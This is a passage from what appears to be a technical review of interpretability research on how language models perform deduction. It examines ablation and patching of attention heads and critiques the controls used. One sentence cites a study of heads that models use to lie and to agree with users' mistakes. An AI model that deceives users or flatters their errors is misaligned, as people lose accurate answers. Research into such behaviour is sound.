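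Late layers continued to depend on the truth values, especially in harder problems. Chen, Yan and Pan measured how much patching the truth values in late layers restored the right answer, and compared this with the difficulty of each category. The correlation was moderate, averaging 0.45 over the eight combinations of model and prompt order. This fits the idea that a model retrieves the truth values again when it hasn't finished processing them in earlier layers. The direction of cause is unclear, since late retrieval could also be a sign of an unreliable method that produces errors.

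### Removing heads by role

The researchers also classified attention heads by where they attend. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to commas. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, carry information to the end of a part of the prompt. Fact-retrieval heads, which are most common from the middle layers on, attend from the expression or the end of the prompt to the earlier words "True" and "False".

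They then replaced the outputs of the top heads in each role with averages and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random heads outside the classified set. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B with the facts first. The measure is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one, and each number is the change from the intact model.

| Heads removed | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
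|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Top heads of all three roles | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.81 |
| Random | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

A change of −0.74 is large and could reduce the probability of the right answer from 95% to 58%. Removing 64 random heads did no harm. The researchers say fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads in Qwen3, but in these results that is true only when they removed 32 or more heads.

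The contrast with random heads partly results from how the researchers chose the heads. They ranked heads by how much damage ablating each one caused, kept the most damaging for classification, and drew the control heads from the rest. The experiment usefully shows that the damage recurs on new prompts, but it would be surprising if ablating the random heads had caused as much. A better test of the roles would be to choose heads by their attention patterns alone, before measuring the effect of ablating them.

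Finding all three roles in every model is also weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier scores each head for each role and assigns the role with the highest score, so every head it considers gets a role. In Qwen3-8B, with the facts first, it labelled 370 of 1,152 heads, a much looser description than Hong and colleagues' list of 13.

Llama and Mistral gave less selective results:

| Model, facts first | Intact accuracy | Transmission heads: 8 removed | Transmission heads: 64 removed |
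|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.8% | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 45.2% | 41.2% |

In Llama, removing eight heads reduced accuracy to 55.2%, and removing more made no further difference. Removing splitting heads, or the top heads of all three roles, gave almost the same accuracy. This is probably because the damaged model gives the same answer to almost every question, and that answer is right for about 55% of the prompts. The intact model scored only 5 points higher, so the test had little room to distinguish one role from another. Llama's result therefore can't show whether its heads have separate functions.

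Mistral's accuracy was high enough before ablation to fall a long way, but ablating random heads also reduced it severely. After the larger ablations, its accuracy also settled at one value, 41.2%, which again suggests that the model was repeating one answer, in this case the less common one.

Chen, Yan and Pan propose that all four models use the same mechanism, but that it is cleaner in models that can do the task easily. The accuracy figures are consistent with this: with the facts first, Qwen3 got about 87% of the full data set right, against about 65% for Llama and Mistral. But the three model families also differ in their training, so ability is only one possible cause.

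The type of intervention may also matter. In Hong and colleagues' sufficiency test, a circuit of 14 heads in Mistral-7B worked while all the other heads were fixed to their values from a closely matched prompt, but only from the letter in the question onwards. Chen, Yan and Pan replaced each head's output at every position with an average over many prompts, which is further from anything the model normally produces. The studies used different problems and different versions of Mistral, but together they suggest that Mistral could have specialised heads despite its sensitivity to random ablation. Repeating the random ablation with values from matched prompts would be a simple check.

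### Only prompts answered correctly twice

For their analysis of mechanisms, Chen, Yan and Pan used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. This makes patching easier to interpret, because the model's answer really does change between the two runs. It also excludes many problems:

| Model | Pairs kept, facts first | Pairs kept, expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 53.9% |
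| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 40.0% |

The published accuracies show what kind of failure this leaves out. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got 86.98% of the original prompts and 88.17% of the altered ones right, and both right in 75.44% of pairs. It therefore got at least one right in

$$86.98 + 88.17 - 75.44 = 99.71\%$$

of pairs, and both wrong in only 0.3%. In the remaining 24.3%, it got exactly one right. Since the right answer differs between the two prompts, this means that it gave the *same* answer to both. Nearly all of its failures were thus failures to change its answer when the facts changed, and the analysis excludes every one of them.

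The filter has the advantage of excluding every pair from a model that always answers "True", but it doesn't exclude lucky guesses. If a model guessed each answer independently, a quarter of its pairs would pass. If Llama solved some problems and guessed the rest, it would need to solve only about 18% to keep 38.4% of pairs, and more than half of the pairs kept would be lucky guesses. These would weaken any sign of a mechanism. If Llama's errors instead resemble Qwen3's, with the same answer to both prompts, almost none of the pairs kept would be lucky guesses.

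If the ablation test used only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, Llama's starting accuracy should have been close to 100%, like Mistral's, but it was 60.2%. Either the filter did not apply to that test in the same way, or Llama's answers changed between the two evaluations.

### Comparison with the syllogism circuit

The heads in Hong and colleagues' models and those that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium have some similar roles:

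| Role | Letter syllogisms, GPT-2 Medium | Rules and facts, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Match a letter with an earlier occurrence | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 match the second B with the first | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 match the C in the question with the C in a rule |
| Bring information to the end of the prompt | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 copy C | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 carry information about the rule |
| Favour the right letter | The same heads, with 11.10 and 19.1 lowering B | 28.12 and 30.9 attend to A |
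| Use truth values | Not needed | 25.7 and 26.12, with weaker evidence for 24.5 and 26.0 |
| Respond to a logical word | Not tested | Not tested; 23.13 and 23.31 in Gemma-2-27B |

Both circuits match letters, move information and select one letter as the answer. Many tasks require these steps, including finding a name in a sentence, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a mechanism specific to logic.

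The circuits select a letter differently. GPT-2 Medium's circuit works largely by lowering the score of the repeated term, while in Gemma the decision heads attend directly to the right letter, and Hong and colleagues report no family of heads that suppresses the wrong one. Repetition would not help much in their problems anyway, because before the model answers the question about C, the letters A, B, C and D have each occurred twice and E once. A preference for the least-mentioned letter would favour E, which is wrong, and would not favour A over B or D. The propositional circuit therefore needs more than the rule that explains the letter syllogisms, and the experiments with swapped rules and reversed facts show part of what else it needs.

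Neither group tested the same heads on both kinds of problem. Gemma-2-9B would be a reasonable model to start with if it completes letter syllogisms reliably. An experimenter could replace the outputs of the 13 heads with their outputs on matched syllogisms and see which replacements reduce the correct term's lead. If the decision heads mattered in both tasks, they might just be selecting letters. It would be more interesting if the operator heads in Gemma-2-27B, which distinguish "or" from "and", also helped it distinguish "all" from "some".

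## Experiments on deduction written out step by step

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to do all of it internally. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so it can write down an intermediate conclusion and then process that text starting from the first layer.

Suppose the rules are "If A then C" and "If C then D", and A is true. To answer immediately whether D is true, the model has to connect the two rules in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that C is true, it can look up one rule at a time, using the written C to get from the first to the second. Written reasoning also greatly reduced the content effect in the models that judged familiar syllogisms.

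Writing out the steps makes claims of necessity harder to interpret, because a model may need a head to choose the next step but not for the rest of the inference. Small losses in accuracy also compound. A model that gets each of ten choices right 98% of the time completes about 82% of its derivations without an error. If an ablation lowers the figure to 90% per choice, the model completes only 35%. The ablated heads would look indispensable, although the model still makes nine out of ten choices correctly. But a model that checks its work may notice a bad step and recover, in which case the final answer would not show the effect of the ablation.

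Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* that methods designed for a single forward pass are too fine-grained for models that write out their reasoning, so they tested the importance of whole sentences. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason at length from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They removed a sentence from a written solution and had the model continue from that point 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared their final answers with those the model gave when the original sentence stayed in place. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations, perhaps because earlier text often determines which calculation comes next.

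### Three choices in one step

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for individual steps of deduction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. Their paper, *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, was later retitled *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. Worked examples in the prompt taught the models a fixed notation, so the researchers knew which token expressed each choice.

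A small problem of this kind might state that A and B are true and give three rules:

> Rule1: If A then C. Rule2: If A, C then D. Rule3: If D then E.

The question is whether E is true. The model keeps a list, KB (for "knowledge base"), of everything it has established:

```
KB = {A, B}
=> F(KB['A'], Rule1) => 'C'
KB = {A, B, C}
=> F(KB['A', 'C'], Rule2) => 'D'
KB = {A, B, C, D}
=> F(KB['D'], Rule3) => 'E'
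```

In the step that derives D, the model first picks A from the list. It then has to close the bracket or add another premise. A alone fits only Rule1, so the model adds C. Next it names Rule2, which needs both A and C. Writing D takes little further work, because D is the letter after "then" in that rule.

The notation puts the premises before the rule, so to choose C on the basis of the rules, the model must already have found one that needs A and C together. When it writes "Rule2", the letters it has to match are already in the text.

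Nguyen and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to every token in correct derivations, and called a token uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. In all four models, most uncertain tokens occurred where the model had to select a premise, decide whether to stop adding premises, or select a rule.

A model may have low confidence even when the inference is easy, because several premises can be logically acceptable and the right token then depends on the search order in the worked examples. The researchers mostly used breadth-first search, which works through the facts already on the list before following up new ones. In one of their problems, the expected text first derives U from O, although the question is about N, which follows directly from M. A model that skipped the step from O to U would reason correctly but fail to match the expected text.

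### Finding the heads behind each choice

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-8B whose attention patterns reflect the reasoning operators in this notation. Rather than rely on attention patterns, Nguyen and colleagues patched activity between pairs of prompts with different correct choices:

| What changes | Choice affected | Heads the comparison should reveal |
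|---|---|---|
| A fact | Which premise to use | Heads that read facts or select a premise |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to add another premise | Heads that read conditions or match them with established facts |
| The condition of one rule | Which rule to use | Heads that read rules or select one |
| The search order in the worked examples | Which premise to use | Heads that read the search order or follow it |

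Suppose the small problem above had a fourth rule, "If G, H then I", which the derivation doesn't use. A change of the second kind could replace Rule3 with "If F then E" and the fourth rule with "If D, B then E". After writing D in the last step, the model should then add B instead of closing the bracket.

To find heads that read information, the researchers patched activity at the words that had changed. To find heads that make a choice, they patched at the token just before it. They scored each head by how much its clean output raised the probability of the right token *t* in the corrupted prompt *p̃*:

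$$\text{AIE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(t_i \mid \tilde p_i,\ \text{head restored}) - P(t_i \mid \tilde p_i)\Big]$$

A head's average indirect effect is the average increase in probability when that head is restored, so a rise from 10% to 42% would be an effect of 32 percentage points. In Llama, one rule-selecting head had an effect of more than 30 points, and the heads with the largest effects in the Qwen models had effects of more than 12 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama relies heavily on this one head. But restoring a head doesn't test whether it is necessary, and they report no experiment that removes only this head.

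A simple matching process could explain a high score for rule selection. In the researchers' example, both the premise in the derivation and the rule change, from O and Rule2 in the clean text to M and Rule5 in the corrupted text. A head that took the last letter written and found the rule with that letter as its condition would identify the right rule in both prompts. Deduction needs this kind of matching, but so do tasks that involve no deduction, such as finding a name in a numbered list.

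Heads that read information were generally in earlier layers than heads that made choices. Path patching in Llama showed that heads 11.12 and 12.3 passed information about rule conditions to 19.12. Several heads had more than one role. Heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 each read facts, rules and rule conditions, and 17.24 contributed to several choices. In the Qwen models, the heads that made choices were the ones that shared roles.

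### Removing the heads during a whole derivation

For the ablation test, Nguyen and colleagues took the five highest-scoring heads in each role, or eight in phi-4, and set their outputs to zero at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the derivation. The reading and choosing heads for one kind of choice made up about 1% of a model's heads, and those for all three kinds about 3%. For comparison, the researchers removed a random 3% of heads and averaged the results of three draws.

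On their synthetic problems, they measured the proportion of correct steps. They had kept only problems whose conclusion could be derived, so a model could have got every final answer right by always writing "True". The intact Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right, and Llama about 50%.

Removing the heads for any one kind of choice did more damage than removing three times as many random heads. Removing all three groups reduced step accuracy to nearly zero in all four models. Because the groups share heads in Llama, they contain at most 24 different heads out of 1,024, while each random set had about 31. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for producing these derivations.

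The ablations also severely lowered scores on two established tests of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4 still scored 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to guessing after incorrect derivations. Random guessing would score 50% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 33.3% on ProofWriter, which has three. If phi-4 guessed but gave no usable answer to 11% or 12% of the questions, it would get almost exactly the scores it did. Always giving the same answer could produce similar scores, depending on how often that answer is right.

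According to the researchers, the damaged models kept the format of a derivation but no longer reasoned meaningfully. The models could still write after the ablation, but it may have damaged something more basic than inference. A model that can't copy its list of established facts from one line to the next will make bad steps even if it can still apply rules. Zeroing the heads throughout the prompt may also have prevented the models from learning the notation from the worked examples.

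A more precise test would remove the heads only at the token before the model chooses a step. The experimenter could write in the correct premise and rule, restore the heads, and let the model continue. If it derived the right letter and finished the problem, the heads would be necessary for choosing that step but not for the rest of the derivation. Repeating the test with the heads still removed would show whether carrying out the step also depends on them.

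### Harm to questions about general knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics. Removing the heads for one kind of choice hurt performance about as much as random ablation, and removing all three groups hurt it substantially more. The paper's introduction understates this result by describing only a slight decrease in general knowledge.

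Even the result for single groups is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers removed about 1% of the heads there but 3% in the random comparison. Per head, the selected heads were therefore about three times as important for MMLU as random ones.

The researchers conclude that the models also use their deductive heads to retrieve and apply broad knowledge. Some overlap is reasonable, because MMLU includes questions on formal logic and mathematics. But the heads could instead support something that both tasks need, such as finding relevant text in the prompt or matching an answer with its label. This explanation fits the results at least as well, so "deductive" is a doubtful name for the heads. Comparing MMLU's logic questions with its history questions would help distinguish the two explanations, as would a task where the model only looks up numbered entries and draws no conclusion.

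A good comparison task leaves room for performance to fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested heads that seemed important for copying in GPT-2 small, using arithmetic as the comparison. The model was already so poor at arithmetic that ablation could hardly make it worse, which should have made the damage to copying look selective. Even so, the difference in damage between the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from what ablating random heads produced (p = 0.078), and less so in a rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274). The models score well above chance on MMLU, so the harm Nguyen and colleagues found there deserves some weight.

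### Ranking heads by how their activity combines

Nguyen and colleagues chose heads because changing their activity affected the answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, instead ranked heads by statistical patterns in their activity, then tested whether the ranking predicted damage. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, so the results concern written reasoning but not deduction from explicit rules.

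The researchers had each model write solutions to ten problems. At every token, they recorded the size of each head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they then calculated how much the current sizes, *a* and *b*, reveal about the next ones:

$$I(a_t, b_t;\ a_{t+1}, b_{t+1})$$

They divided this information into parts. A head's preservation score measures information that both heads in a pair carry individually and continue to carry at the next token. Its composition score measures information that is available only from the two heads together, both now and at the next token. Averaging over all the pairs that include head *h* gives its place in the ranking:

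$$S(h) = S_{\text{comp}}(h) - S_{\text{pres}}(h)$$

Zhang and colleagues call heads with high scores composition-oriented. These heads were mostly in the middle layers, and preservation-oriented heads were more common near the start and end of the network.

The researchers removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most composition-oriented, starting with the most preservation-oriented, or in random order. They left the first and last layers intact and measured accuracy on GSM8K at each stage. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when they started with composition-oriented heads, more slowly in random order, and slowest when they started with preservation-oriented heads. They report the same general pattern for Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They plot the results as curves but do not give the size of the differences in the text.

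This ranking has an advantage over one based on ablation effects, because a head doesn't score high simply because ablating it damages the model. But the recorded sizes measure only the strength of a head's output, not its content. Two heads can have jointly predictable sizes without combining two premises or two numbers, so "composition" here means a statistical relationship, not a known reasoning step.

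Layer position could also explain the order of the curves. If heads in the middle layers matter more in general, removing composition-oriented heads would do the most damage, removing heads from the outer layers the least, and removing random heads something in between. Removing random heads from the same layers as the composition-oriented ones would be a better control.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a classifier recognised patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" in new words most easily from the middle layers. They interpret this as evidence of abstract rules. But the patterns consist entirely of repetition, which a model can detect without making an inference.

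The random control also needs to be repeated with many different heads. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one selected head reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. In the second model, which has about 7 billion parameters, removing one of three randomly chosen early heads reduced accuracy by 45.4 points, while removing either of the others changed it by less than 2 points. The paper draws no causal conclusion, partly because the ablated models may have lost the ability to produce a readable answer. It recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers and reporting how often the output keeps its format.

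### Models trained to reason at length

Bogdan and colleagues searched R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They removed the heads with the strongest concentration, using a control matched by layer, and had the model attempt 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Other heads from the same layers |
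|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads had no significant effect. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, while removing 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, about three quarters as much. The difference was significant (p = 0.02) and remained so when the researchers excluded unfinished answers. The model depends somewhat more on receiver heads than on others, but these results are far from showing that it needs a small set of heads to reason.

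The difference from Nguyen and colleagues' 3% may come from how each team selected heads. Patching a head measures its importance more directly than checking whether it attends to important sentences. The tasks also differ. A fixed notation gives the model few other ways to reach the answer, while a solution of several thousand words gives it many chances to go back and correct itself.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared models before and after training for extended reasoning and looked for heads that became active in the later version. They then set about 5 to 10 of these "reasoning heads" to zero in two distilled models. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics, with the intact model first:

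| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.0% → 26.6% | 26.6% → 16.6% | 66.2% → 59.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.0% → 53.3% | 43.3% → 46.6% | 81.9% → 78.3% |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem. The larger model scored higher on both AIME tests without the heads. These results don't support a claim that the models need the heads.

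Removing the heads that Park and colleagues had found with trivia questions had a much larger effect on the smaller model. Its score fell to zero on every test, including a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, so these scores are weak evidence about its reasoning.

The search for reasoning heads contrasted openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with the more direct openings of the earlier models. Heads that produce a conversational style could therefore have scored well even if they did nothing to solve the problem.

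Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 80.0%, but they found no heads that were active only in that mode. They ablated heads only when extended reasoning was off, so they didn't test whether extended reasoning depends on heads that both modes share.

The largest models in these experiments have about 14 billion parameters. There appears to be no published test of whether any of the strongest current models needs particular heads for written deduction. Outside researchers can't run one on models whose weights are private, though the developers could. The test should let the model reason in its own words, remove the candidate heads only where it applies a rule, and restore them afterward. If the model got that step wrong but later corrected it, it would need those heads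 for the step but not for reaching the conclusion.

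## Whether different kinds of reasoning share components

An attention head that helps a model complete syllogisms might also help it apply an "if" rule, rank objects or explain a puzzling event. To test this directly, an experimenter would identify the heads used in one kind of reasoning, remove them and measure how much performance drops on another kind. No published study appears to have done this with syllogisms and another form of deduction. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the components found in separate searches, which is a weaker test.

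### Removing heads found on another task

The following results are invented, but they show what a convincing experiment would look like:

| Heads removed | Syllogisms | "If" rules | Finding a name in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Heads found on syllogisms | 52% | 60% | 84% |

Here, removing the syllogism heads lowers accuracy on "if" rules by 25 points more than removing random heads does, but lowers accuracy on finding a name by only 3 points more. The two kinds of deduction would therefore share heads that simple retrieval hardly needs. If accuracy on finding a name without the syllogism heads were 60% instead of 84%, the shared heads would more likely do something general, such as matching words.

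The model's starting accuracy on the two tasks should be similar, because a task the model barely manages may collapse after any damage. The experimenter should also repeat the test in the other direction, because the heads found on "if" rules might include all the syllogism heads and many others.

Li and Subramani come closest to this design. They found that removing another task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks harms performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. But MLP blocks make up much of these circuits. In the two Gemma 2 models, one search method produced circuits that were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and they are most of the components that tasks share. The few shared attention heads in that model had general-purpose roles.

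Kim and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested their syllogism circuit, so a circuit of attention heads like theirs could be more specific to its task than Li and Subramani's results suggest. Boolean logic, the task closest to deduction, was also the one whose circuit mattered little more than random components. Li and Subramani's study is therefore good evidence that many tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, but weak evidence about whether forms of deduction share attention heads.

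Sharing may also change during training. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B during training and found that examples of the same task shared most components during the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer later. The model performed near chance for most of that time, so they could not tell how much those components mattered.

### Counting shared heads

Suppose that a model has 400 heads, and that separate searches find 20 heads for syllogisms and 20 for "if" rules, with 5 heads on both lists. If the second search had picked its heads at random, the expected number in common would be

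$$\frac{20 \times 20}{400} = 1$$

The probability of exactly *k* shared heads follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{380}{20-k}}{\binom{400}{20}}$$

Adding up the probabilities for 5 or more gives about 0.18%, so chance is a poor explanation of the overlap.

This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be selected. If both searches select only from the same 100 heads in the middle layers, the expected overlap rises to 20 × 20 / 100 = 4, so an overlap of 5 is close to what chance would produce. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads that models use both to lie and to agree with users' mistakes, therefore also compares its overlaps with random draws matched by layer. In the largest models it covers, the shared heads were sufficient to produce the behaviour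 but not uniquely necessary for it.

An overlap greater than chance is also little evidence of what the heads do. The 5 shared heads might copy letters to the end of the prompt, while the 15 others on each list process "all" or "if". A head could also be on both lists because it helps with one task but makes the right answer less likely in the other, as several heads in the syllogism circuit do for syllogisms.

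### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for two groups of tasks. Formal tasks require getting the language right, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". Functional tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or completing a date. They searched for a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits by intersection over union, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

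The median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was 0.11, which means that two circuits of equal size would share only about a fifth of their connections. This is still well above the overlap expected between random circuits, since the average circuit contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

The reasoning tasks did not form a group. Naming a later year, which the researchers class as formal reasoning, overlapped most with three grammatical tasks. Its overlap with arithmetic was not especially high, though the researchers tested arithmetic only in Llama 3 8B.

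Three other tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.27: finding the right name in a sentence, giving the colour of an object, and identifying which object is in which box. Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 Medium reuses heads for the first two. Hanna and colleagues extend that finding to larger models and to the box task. All three tasks require the model to find the relevant item in the prompt and repeat it, so the shared components may well be used for retrieval.

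Every circuit contained every MLP. When the researchers excluded the parts common to all the tasks, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The common MLPs therefore don't explain all the overlap.

Hanna and colleagues also measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, which they call cross-task faithfulness. A circuit with a score of 1 would match the intact model.

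| Circuit and test task | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Each circuit scores at least 0.85 on its own task, so a score of 0.14 means that a typical functional circuit is far from being able to do another functional task. Still, scores were higher within the groups than between them, and a cluster analysis of the scores separated the formal tasks from the functional ones.

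Hanna and colleagues consider this measure important because, unlike simple overlap, it accounts for how much each component matters. But it can understate sharing. If two tasks use chains of ten connections that differ in only one, each circuit may fail on the other's task despite sharing nine tenths of the mechanism. The measure can also overrate a borrowed circuit that happens to leave out components that work against the right answer. Removing the shared components from an otherwise intact model would avoid the first problem, though backup heads could then compensate and reduce the measured damage.

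### Statements with "if" and "all"

Chauhan and colleagues compared two kinds of rule more directly, using the fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek and Gemma models they also used to study punctuation. They replaced the activity at the last word of a rule with activity from another prompt, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model answered as though the original prompt had contained the word from the other prompt.

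In one of their examples, the rule is "If Dave is nice then he is happy". They replace the activity at "happy" with activity from "great" and ask whether Dave is great. In an example with "all", the rule is "All blue things are nice". They again insert the activity from "great" and ask whether all blue things are great.

With "if", GPT-2 gave the expected new answer about 50% of the time when the researchers intervened in the first layer, but only about 5% of the time from layer 6 onwards. The other two models started lower and fell similarly. With "all", the rate never fell below about 40% in any model, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it was constant across layers. They conclude that models finish processing an "if" rule early but keep returning to an "all" rule.

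A simpler explanation for the results with "all" is that the intervention had no effect in any layer. A model normally reads its answer from the last token, so changing an earlier word in the final layer can't affect the answer, because no later layer is left to carry the change to that token. The 40% in the final layer must therefore be how often the model would have given the expected answer anyway, which is not far above chance with three possible answers. The rate also stayed constant down to the final layer, as it would if the intervention had no effect.

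The questions also differ in that deciding whether Dave is great requires combining the rule with the fact that Dave is nice, while the question about blue things only repeats the altered rule. Chauhan and colleagues call their interpretation speculative and say that the effects may reflect general syntax processing instead of reasoning. The experiment does not show whether "if" and "all" use the same components. A better comparison would ask about one individual in both cases, with rules such as "If Dave is nice then Dave is happy" and "All nice people are happy", and report how often the model gives the expected answer without any intervention.

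### Heads that respond to true and false statements

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a more promising candidate for a shared component. Its problems combine facts in the prompt with a relation the model learned in training. For example, the prompt might state that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". In another version, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a complete statement follows.

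Researchers traced circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, an older model with 3,120 attention heads, and found four heads that respond to whether a statement is true. Heads 14.18 and 14.46 become active when a pair in the statement matches a pair in the facts, and heads 14.0 and 15.51 when the pairs don't match. The model uses heads that respond to a match both to judge statements and, through a worked example in the prompt, to complete them.

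The researchers tested these heads by making the "true" heads attend as expected and disabling the "false" heads when the right answer was "Yes", and doing the reverse when it was "No". Average accuracy on three judging tasks rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, using the corresponding heads in each model. Because the researchers used the right answer to decide which heads to activate, the gains show that the heads can control the verdict, but not that the models need them.

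Ni and colleagues then took the activity of the four heads in Vicuna-33B on two unrelated data sets and trained small classifiers on it:

| | Does one sentence follow from another or contradict it? | Is a statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier using the four heads | 87.1% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna-33B itself | 96.8% | 89.7% |

This is a lot of information from four numbers. But as with any probe, the model may never use this information, and the classifiers may have used the heads differently on the two data sets. Ni and colleagues did not test this, but they could do so simply by disabling the four heads, measuring the model's accuracy on both data sets, and comparing the drop with that from disabling other heads in layers 14 and 15.

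If the heads proved necessary for both data sets, they would also be relevant to the content effect. The first data set tests whether a model can identify what follows from a sentence, and the second tests whether it knows what is true of the world. A head that gave the same signal for both could help explain why models confuse validity with plausibility.

### Ranking objects

Barbara is valid because inclusion is transitive. So is rank, which makes transitive inference about rank one of the syllogism's nearest relatives.

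*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* studied transitive inference in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers ranked seven images from A to G and trained the networks only on neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C. They then tested the networks on pairs further apart in the ranking.

One network learned a single fixed ranking during training and stored it in its weights. It did better than chance on the new pairs, and its accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in the ranking, as it does in people and animals. Another network was given a new ranking in every prompt. It relied on matching and copying, and failed to generalise. Training on distant pairs helped, but adding MLPs didn't.

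In this second network, the head whose removal hurt performance most barely showed the matching pattern. When the researchers kept only this head and one other in the second layer, performance depended on how strongly the other head matched items.

A network first trained to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt gave a different result. It then made transitive inferences about new rankings, but its attention was spread over many positions and the researchers found no matching circuit. They inspected its attention without removing heads, so a few heads could still be necessary. Even so, the familiar attention pattern appeared only in the network that failed to make these inferences, and searching for that pattern would not have identified the network that succeeded.

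The failed network also did better than chance on some distant pairs because they included A or G. A is always the higher item and G always the lower, so a network can judge A against D without working through the items between them. Nine of the 15 non-neighbouring pairs include A or G. In a three-term syllogism, the subject and predicate of the conclusion are always at the ends of the chain, so a model could use the same shortcut every time. Longer chains would be a better test because they allow conclusions about terms that are not at the ends. For example, "All A are B", "All B are C", "All C are D" and "All D are E" imply that all B are D.

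However, a mechanism for ranking would not be enough for syllogisms. If a network ranks items by giving each one a number, those numbers always determine how A and C compare, even when both rank below B. But "All A are B" and "All C are B" leave the relation between A and C open. A model that treated inclusion as a ranking could get Barbara right but draw invalid conclusions from such premises.

### Deduction in a two-layer transformer

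In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to decide whether one implication follows from five others. For example, "A implies E" follows from "A implies B", "B implies C", "C implies D" and "D implies E". The models learned to write out the chain before giving the answer.

A model with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs reached almost 100% accuracy on new examples after training on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible problems. Only about 20% of this model's training runs converged within 250 epochs.

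The successful models solve the problem by repeating two operations:

1. To complete a rule, the model has written "A implies" and searches the given rules for one that starts with A. It finds "A implies B" and copies B.
2. To continue the chain, it searches for a rule that starts with B, and copies B as the start of the next line.

At the end, the model checks whether one of the rules it has written ends with the letter it needs to reach. The second layer's head works much like an induction head both when the model completes a rule and when it continues the chain. Over 4,096 new problems, the head gave the expected source an average of 99.2% of its attention in the first operation and 99.8% in the second.

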